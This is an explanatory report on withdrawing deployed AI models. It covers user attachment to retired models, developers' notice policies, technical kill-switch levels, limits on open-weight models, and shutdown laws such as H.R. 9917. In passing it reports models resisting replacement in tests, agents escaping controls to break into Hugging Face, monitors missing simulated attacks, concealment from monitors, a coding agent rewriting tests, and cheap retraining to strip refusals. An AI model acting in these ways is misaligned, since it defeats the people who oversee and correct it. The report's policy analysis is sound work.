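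### What the #keep4o campaigners wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person wrote about a companion called Rui that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o. Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss "a huge blow". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions from Japanese users, including one who cried all morning.

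Lai also found that people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to talk about rights. Such language appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of those that didn't. It appeared in 52% of posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger, though perhaps not the grief, by keeping the old model available for a while.

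Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to the model, and about 1% for compensation or similar redress. Only 2.3% of all posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

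Neither study can show what most GPT-4o users thought. Lai studied posts from 381 accounts, and Wu studied posts from 6,270. Even the larger number would be less than 1% of the remaining daily users if there were 800,000 of them. People who moved to GPT-5 without objecting had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used a language model to sort the posts into categories, and has so far published checks on only part of that work.

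Many of the campaigners called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and concluded that something other than empathy was different. The campaigners may have misjudged what they had lost, but they would still have lost something. Someone who has spent a year learning how a model jokes and when it needs correcting loses that familiarity even if its replacement scores just as well for empathy.

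### Replika's users after the 2023 update

Replika is an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, which runs Replika, tightened its age checks and also removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

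*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February 2023. Posts containing phrases associated with poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) before the update to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) after it. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The fivefold increase in the mental health measure is based on 67 posts. People can write "I feel alone" without being ill, and users upset by the change had more reason to post than those who hardly noticed it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the increase alongside a claim of causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the forum data cannot establish causation.

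They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold. If it turned cold but users could go back to the old version, the average was 39, still well above 8. When the companion stayed the same, offering that option raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

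Even an improvement could cause some distress. In another experiment, the average mourning rating rose from 14 to 21 when people imagined that their companion had become better at understanding them. These studies can show that the imagined update caused the difference in ratings, but people do not always predict their feelings accurately.

Leaving a companion app unchanged can also harm its users. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021, before Luka removed anything. Some users felt that their Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to, much as in an unhealthy human relationship. A company that keeps such a product unchanged to spare its users distress may be making them more dependent on it.

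### How much notice do developers give?

Developers' formal policies for retiring models mainly cover their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. The table compares these policies with the notice OpenAI gave ChatGPT users.

| Service | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, generally available models | At least six months |
| OpenAI's API, specialised variants and image models | At least three months |
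| OpenAI's API, preview models | Sometimes only two weeks |
| Anthropic's API, publicly released models | At least 60 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice if safety or the law requires it. It has also given less than the six months in its current policy. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would remove the remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027. It has not explained why the notice was shorter, though it may have adopted the six-month policy after that announcement.

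Anthropic now gives developers less notice before it retires a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, developers had about six months to move away from Claude Opus 3 but have 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, which retires on 22 January 2027. Sixty days is enough to change a model's name in a program and test the result, but it would be tight for a company whose software needs a new security review, like the Pentagon contractors that had to replace Claude. Google Cloud gives some of its models a "not before" retirement date, so customers know the earliest each one could be withdrawn.

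Large customers can also get extra time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations keep certain older models for a limited period, and OpenAI may sell developers dedicated capacity to run a retired model. People with a $20 subscription have neither option, although losing a model may affect a lonely user more than it affects a business with an IT department.

Anthropic has gone furthest in making retirement reversible. In November 2025 it published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring back a withdrawn model, and researchers could return to it if someone later discovers that it did harm. Storing weights costs little compared with running a model for the public, and Anthropic says the cost of running models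 grows roughly in line with their number.

Users have no right to a preserved model. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying customers, partly because many people were fond of it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to doing the same for other models.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. One reason is that some Claude models behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes gentler retirements will make this less likely. Another reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that it thinks models might have interests that matter morally. Claude Sonnet 3.6's recorded preferences included more support for users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic then published a trial version of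 a guidance page for them. There is little evidence yet on whether such guidance helps.

### TikTok and a ban that lasted half a day

The US government tried to remove TikTok against its owner's wishes. The app's main attraction is its recommendation system, which uses AI to choose each person's next video. In April 2024, when about 170 million Americans used TikTok, Congress passed a law requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the US business by 19 January 2025. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. If ByteDance refused to sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting TikTok or risk penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users.

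The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying on the concern about data. TikTok shut down for US users late the next evening and returned about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised a reprieve. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he renewed the order repeatedly over the next year. In January 2026 a new company took over the US business. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

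TikTok had 170 million users, but their direct pressure on Congress had failed. In March 2024 TikTok sent users a message urging them to call Congress, and they swamped its phone lines. A House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to none that same day, and the full House passed it by 352 to 65 within a week. Some members said the calls had shown them how easily TikTok could mobilise Americans.

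Most US adults did not oppose a ban on TikTok either. The Pew Research Center found that support for a ban fell from 50% in early 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, but only 28% opposed one by then, and the rest were unsure.

Trump had his own reasons for keeping TikTok available. He had tried to ban it in 2020, but later campaigned on it and credited it with helping him win young voters. Investors had a financial stake in its survival, as they do in other AI services. One of them, Jeff Yass, was a major Republican donor whose firm owned about 15% of ByteDance. Trump met him in March 2024, shortly before publicly opposing a ban, but said they had not discussed TikTok. Outsiders can't know how much Yass's interests mattered. Users probably influenced Trump mostly as an audience he wanted to reach, so they had much less control over the outcome than such a large group might be expected to have.

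India's government banned TikTok in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, although the app had around 200 million users there. The ban was still in force five years later. Many Indians moved to Instagram and YouTube, which also use AI to recommend videos, so the ban replaced one automated system with others. A determined government can remove a very popular product, at least when people can switch to similar ones.

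### Character.AI outlived its company's finances

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, including fictional heroes and romantic partners. Families sued the company over the deaths of minors who used its product. The first lawsuit, in October 2024, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had grown attached to a chatbot before he killed himself. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters but left adults' access unchanged.

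Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A bankrupt company's product may survive because a working service with loyal users is worth more to creditors than unused code. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the service will keep running.

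Users' conversations were part of what Character.AI's buyer wanted. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that state attorneys general objected to the transfer. The deal gives the new owner adults' data but excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. People who depend on a character will not suddenly lose it, but they may have told it things they never meant a later owner to have.

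A bankruptcy court mainly tries to get a fair return for creditors. It can also protect privacy, but it does not hold a general inquiry into whether a product does more harm than good. The lawsuits helped change who could use Character.AI, but none of them shut it down.

### When users want a product that may harm them

A company that considers withdrawing such a product has to protect people from harm without causing needless distress, and adults can fairly object if it decides for them. These concerns conflicted sharply when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but hardly at all when it rolled back its sycophantic update, because that update was harmful and almost nobody was attached to it.

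Some people took the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence against the model. Wu records that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat reports the argument that a model becomes dangerous because its users fight its retirement. This argument has some merit, since training a model to win approval can also make people attached to it, and attached users make a faulty model harder to remove. But if every objection counted as evidence against the product, users could never make a case for keeping anything. In 1985 angry customers got Coca-Cola to bring back its old recipe within three months, and nobody took their anger as evidence against the drink.

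Direct evidence of harm should count for more than how strongly users feel. Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had caused serious harm, including four suicides. OpenAI cited low use and improvements in newer models as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o, not these allegations. If it thought the model was too dangerous to keep, it is hard to see why some customers had it for seven weeks longer than others. But 15 days' notice was very little for people who relied on the model if OpenAI thought it was safe enough.

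Longer notice gives attached users more time to adjust, but it also leaves vulnerable users exposed to harm for longer. Suppose a companion app has 800,000 users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each month. Giving six months' notice instead of withdrawing the app immediately would mean 48 more people harmed, which is a lot of harm to accept for a gentler ending. If the rate were one in ten million, the expected number would be about 0.5, and the distress of abrupt removal could easily matter more. Companies rarely know this rate, and they have little incentive to publish it when they do.

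Willison describes the same conflict on a smaller scale. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to stop telling people whether to leave their partners and instead help them think it through. The new behavior is probably safer, but someone who already relies on the model for such advice would feel the change as a sudden loss of support.

A company can sometimes change a product for some users instead of keeping or removing it for everyone. Character.AI restricted minors, who were at greater risk and less able to judge it. Luka restored Replika's old version only for existing users, which spared those who were already attached and stopped new people from becoming attached. Neither measure protects an adult who is already being harmed, and age checks can fail. *Alignment Is Not Enough* would also require companies to tell users that a product is designed to create attachment, to watch for dependence, and to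 offer support before changing a companion's personality.

It is still uncertain whether advance notice reduces users' distress. Wu found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, when users had 15 days' warning, and not in August 2025, when they had none. The warning may have given campaigners time to organise, or people may have protested harder because they expected this removal to be final. Counting posts cannot settle the question, but a developer could learn more by surveying a random sample of users, including those who never complained, before a retirement and again a few months later.

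## What are the technical means of stopping a deployed model?

A company that decides to withdraw a model may not be the only one able to stop it from running. An AI service usually depends on equipment with several owners, and each owner can cut the service off at a different point.

### One request, from the office to the chips

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office clicks "summarise" on a claim file. The office's application adds instructions, such as "list any missing documents", and sends the text over the internet to the model's developer, along with a key, a secret code that identifies the office's account. The developer's interface checks that the key is valid and that the office has not exceeded its usage limits, and a filter may look for prohibited requests. The interface then passes the text to a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud provider, a company that rents out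 computing power. Chips there use the model's parameters to compute the summary, which travels back the same way.

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls each point where someone could stop a system an intervention level. Every level has at least one owner with the technical control to stop the system there. That owner can act narrowly or broadly, for example by blocking one internet address or many, or by disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre. The table applies this scheme to the office's request.

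| Level | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The benefits office | Hide the "summarise" button from one team | Remove the tool from every computer |
| Developer's interface | The developer | Cancel the office's key | Refuse all requests to the model |
| Network | Internet and cloud companies | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
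| Cloud service | The cloud provider | Close one customer's account | Stop offering the model to anyone |
| Hardware | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

Disconnecting one chip would hardly affect the office, because other chips could answer its next request. But it might interrupt other customers, because a busy service processes many customers' requests on the same chips. Disconnecting hardware therefore works well for stopping everything in a building, but not for stopping one customer. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can just unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

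The developer does not control every level. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* says that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. A developer would apparently need Amazon to stop its model there, much as Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The developer may also know less about misuse. For some models, AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days to check them for abuse, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS does not share them with the developer. Customers can also block models themselves, and AWS publishes a sample rule that blocks every model on Bedrock except Amazon's Nova family.

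### Limits short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early account of how a developer could respond to a danger it discovers after release. It sorts the options into five kinds. Companies were already using some of these before 2023 and have since used all five.

| Kind of limit | How it works | Example |
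|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests | Commercial interfaces commonly limit requests per minute |
| Capabilities | Filter answers or disable features | Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 after the jailbreak |
| Uses | Prohibit some applications | Anthropic barred Claude from lethal autonomous warfare |
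| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

A developer can combine these limits. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send more prompts each hour, and some of them use the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores a limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. In another case, a company considers the same exception but rejects it because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

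People may be too slow to apply any of these limits. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. They suggest acting on weak evidence when the response is mild, such as filtering answers, and requiring stronger evidence for a shutdown. If false alarms were frequent, customers would lose access needlessly and staff would learn to ignore warnings. They also cite Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. In their third case, the leader of a security team shuts down a model before dawn while the chief executive is asleep.

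OpenAI has since adopted a similar procedure, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It did so after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because shutting down costs them money and helps competitors. OpenAI's rule partly deals with this by making a pause the default, so nobody has to volunteer to order one. The company says the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but designing a monitor is easier when the incident has already happened.

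Salesforce's MuleSoft sells businesses an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials, such as passwords, that an agent needs to act.

These measures depend on someone noticing the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. There were 20 attacks it never caught and only eight it caught every time. A model might also try to prevent people from stopping it, which would make these measures less reliable.

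### Who else loses the service?

Organisations often resort to broad measures because they lack the information to act narrowly, and broad measures harm more people because they stop more unrelated work. If a developer knows which of its 10,000 customers is using its model to write malicious software, it can cancel that customer's access key. Otherwise, it may have to restrict the model for all 10,000. A cloud provider that knew only which building the requests came from might shut down the whole data centre, including online shops and payroll systems that had never used the model. Anthropic cut off American customers in June because it could not check who was a foreign national.

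Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want anyone who orders a shutdown to first find out where the incident is coming from and which action would end it with the least disruption. The person giving the order also needs to know who controls that action, how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. Who may lawfully give the order is a separate question.

Even a complete list of customers may not show a developer who depends on its model, because customers may have customers of their own. Suppose a hospital's emergency department summarises patients' notes with a tool bought from a medical software company. That company sends the notes to a supplier that specialises in medical text, and the supplier sends them to a developer's model. The developer sees only the supplier's account. If the supplier serves 20 software companies that each serve 30 hospitals, 600 hospitals depend on that account.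 If the developer cancelled the account's key, its records would show one customer losing access, but the tool would stop working in 600 emergency departments.

The warning would reach doctors slowly. The developer would email the supplier, whose engineers would tell the software companies, which would then have to work out which hospitals used the tool. In the meantime, a doctor might see an error message and go back to reading the notes. If the supplier's program automatically switched to a weaker model instead, the result could be more dangerous, because summaries would keep appearing and the doctor might not know that they now left out more allergies.

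O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who has access to a model, how they access it, and where it runs. They also recommend that developers warn safety-critical customers first and require them by contract to prepare fallbacks. But they acknowledge that people who use a model through another company's application are harder to identify, and that customers may prepare badly even when their contracts require preparation. Some records already exist. According to AWS's *Model access*, most customers have to complete a form before they first use an Anthropic model on Bedrock. Such a form can identify the supplier in the hospital example, but the supplier may not know which hospitals its customers serve.

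Stopping a model was simpler when little else depended on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues observed that neither had been available long enough for many other services to rely on it, and worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more services came to rely on them.

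### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The hospital's chain runs through an interface that the developer controls, but an open-weight model doesn't need one. If the benefits office downloaded such a model and ran it on its own computers, the "summarise" button would work without a key, an account or any contact with the developer. If the developer deleted the original file from its website, the office's copy would still work, as would any copies the office had passed on. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

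Limits on capabilities are also weak, because whoever holds the parameters can retrain the model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an assessment of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the share of dangerous requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The same property protects users who depend on a model. Nobody could withdraw the office's copy at 15 days' notice, the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but the office could still switch it off whenever it liked.

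Cloud providers can stop the copies of a model that they host. AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* lists the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Qwen and Z.AI among its suppliers, so AWS could withdraw their models from Bedrock. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could also trace a harmful open-weight model to the customer running it and turn that copy off. They expect this to reach most large-scale uses, which run on rented servers, but investigators would first have to work out which provider was hosting the model. This method would not reach a copy on a company's own machines.

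Controls built into chips could stop those copies. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. Both ideas are still proposals. Countries would have to agree to put these controls in all advanced chips, and older chips would presumably keep working without them. Shutting off a chip would also stop everything else running on it.

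### Chinese models inside American companies

A joint report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (November 2026) found that US startups and large corporations are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Bot Mutiny notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may never run a model it downloads, or may run a single copy for millions of customers.

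Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It runs the models on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so sales records would not show that they use the models.

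Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen warn that removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to "rip and replace".

The comparison with network equipment is more convincing about finding the models than about replacing them. Equipment stays where engineers installed it, but a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. A Cursor customer who had promised to avoid Chinese AI could have broken that promise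 without knowing it.

Replacement may be much quicker once a company knows which models it uses. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models into substantial use. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. The chairmen themselves write that replacing adapted copies "can take months of work". Removing the models from the whole economy, where many users don't know they have one, could plausibly take years, but that looks too long for a company like DoorDash. But the substitutes might be worse or more expensive. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

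These estimates also assume that another model would take over. If people handled Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges instead, and each exchange took five minutes, the work would take 400,000 minutes a day. That would require 1,000 people, each working 400 productive minutes.

The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Cursor's customers could have learned about Moonshot's model from such a list, if Anysphere had filled it in honestly.

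## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown?

A company can usually withdraw its own model, and a cloud provider can close a customer's account, but an official needs a law to force either of them to act. US agencies can stop some ordinary AI systems under consumer law or the government's own rules. No US federal statute was written to stop a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department resorted to export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The European Union and China have more direct powers.

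### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security power over the largest AI systems, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office published a text of it dated 13 July.

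The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill mostly to major developers and systems builders. The bill would not cover a hospital that only uses a model, or a developer that kept its strongest model for its own staff. However, the secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the bill's coverage could change greatly without another vote in Congress.

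Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. These measures would not affect copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu and Moran say the bill would establish this graduated framework, but the text only requires the secretary to consider it. A separate rule gives firmer protection against excessive orders by requiring any emergency order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

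An order requires a "covered incident", and the bill defines four kinds. All of them must happen outside structured testing.

| Covered incident | Must it have caused harm? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No |
| Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage | Yes |
| It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
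| It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend ("loss of control") | No |

The last of these is very broad. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, so the bill, read literally, would let the secretary issue an order over it. Keeping the response sensible would then depend mostly on the proportionality rule.

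The power is narrow in another way, because the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, described the power as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the provisions on what companies must be able to do. An official with strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster could not use the emergency power until an incident had occurred.

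### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users where it can. Homeland Security checks that the company has complied and reports to Congress.

The company has 48 hours after the order to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that asks at the deadline might hear nothing until a week after the order. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

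A company that broke the bill's general rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could face up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger penalty would be ruinous. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $185 million a day. If an order covered all its models, the fine for ignoring it would be about a ninth of the revenue Anthropic would lose by complying. A court order, which the Attorney General could seek, is a more serious threat to a company of that size because defying a court can lead to much larger fines and to personal consequences for executives.

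### Would the bill have covered the incidents that prompted it?

According to the sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses two incidents. One is the break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. The other is the jailbreak of Fable 5, after which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

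The bill probably would not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model the company had not released. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only technology that a company offers to others. Homeland Security could argue that the incident no longer counted as a test once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment". That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't satisfy the requirement that the company offer the model to others.

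The Fable 5 case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers had persuaded the model to do something it should have refused, which is different from the model pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody had died or lost $100 million. Fable 5 was also three days old, so it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" in the revenue test means that particular model, the bill would not have covered Anthropic, and it would not cover any new model for at least its first months on sale. Homeland Security might avoid this by treating all versions of Claude as one technology. Congress could avoid it by counting the company's total revenue, as California does in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI.

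These look like drafting faults that lawmakers could fix. But the jailbreak also raises the question of whether the government should be able to stop a model because of what people might do with it, and better drafting won't settle that. The bill's triggers mostly concern what the model does by itself.

### The bill's chances and its rivals

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. That would be less of a setback than usual, because House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November and, according to Broadband Breakfast, will set the House's agenda in the new Congress.

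Other federal bills give the power to different people. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It aims to let businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). This would be more useful to an organisation like the benefits office, which has more reason to worry about an agent that someone has connected to its files than about a national emergency. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, concerns oversight of the most advanced models. As introduced, it would bar states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the terms in a summary Trahan published in November, states could instead keep stricter laws. Lieu also opposes a federal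 standard that would stop states from having stricter laws.

That dispute matters because the states may act first. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said in September that the state could next consider "AI kill switches" (Clark, 2026, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*). The TERMINATOR Act is a state bill that would extend the AI safeguards taking effect in New York in January.

California came close to requiring a kill switch two years before Lieu's bill. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a rule based on a model's cost could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did serious harm. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917.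 SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents but gives no official the power to shut a model down.

### What European authorities can stop

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems based on what they are for, so its powers cover much more ordinary software. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who gets public benefits, screening job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. If the benefits office were in the EU, its tool would be high-risk.

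The Act gives several people a duty or power to stop such a system. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. A provider with reason to think the system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An organisation using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The office's director could not simply wait for another audit after learning about the wrongful refusals.

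If none of them acts, a national market surveillance authority can investigate. It can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, normally within 15 working days. If the operator fails to comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system. It can also require action on a system that meets every rule but still endangers people. The operator normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides, unless the matter is too urgent.

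For general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, the power belongs to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because a percentage fine grows with turnover, it is harder for a very large company to treat as a running cost than a fixed daily fine would be.

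The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from the same day. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities have to rely on the Act's bans and on older laws. Italy, for example, used data protection law for its 2023 orders against ChatGPT and Replika.

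The Act exempts some high-risk systems already in use and gives others more time to comply. Suppose a bank and the benefits office each adopt a high-risk tool in 2026. The bank's tool stays exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone significantly changes its design after the rules start to apply. The office's tool must comply by 2 August 2030, the Act's deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Lawmakers had good reason to avoid making thousands of existing systems unlawful on one day, but the exemption adds a legal cause of entrenchment to the technical ones, because a supplier that redesigns a faulty old tool brings it under the new rules. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to both tools.

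### Britain and China

The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026, so there is no common approach even among countries with large AI industries.

China's rules cover both emergency response and control of information. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prepare emergency plans and activate them when an incident occurs. The government's 2023 measures on generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also restrict or end service to users who break the law with their services. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. In 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee added guidance on responding to generative AI incidents, which it grades by severity.

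These powers would let Chinese officials act on evidence, including a chatbot's political answers, that would not meet any of H.R. 9917's triggers. Such broad powers make a shutdown order easier to issue, but officials can also use them to suppress a product that endangers nobody.

### Orders to delete a model

Most harmful systems will never cause a covered incident. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has dealt with some of these systems by making companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which had misled users of its photo storage app about how it used face recognition, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with their pictures. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data that a weight-loss app had unlawfully collected from children.

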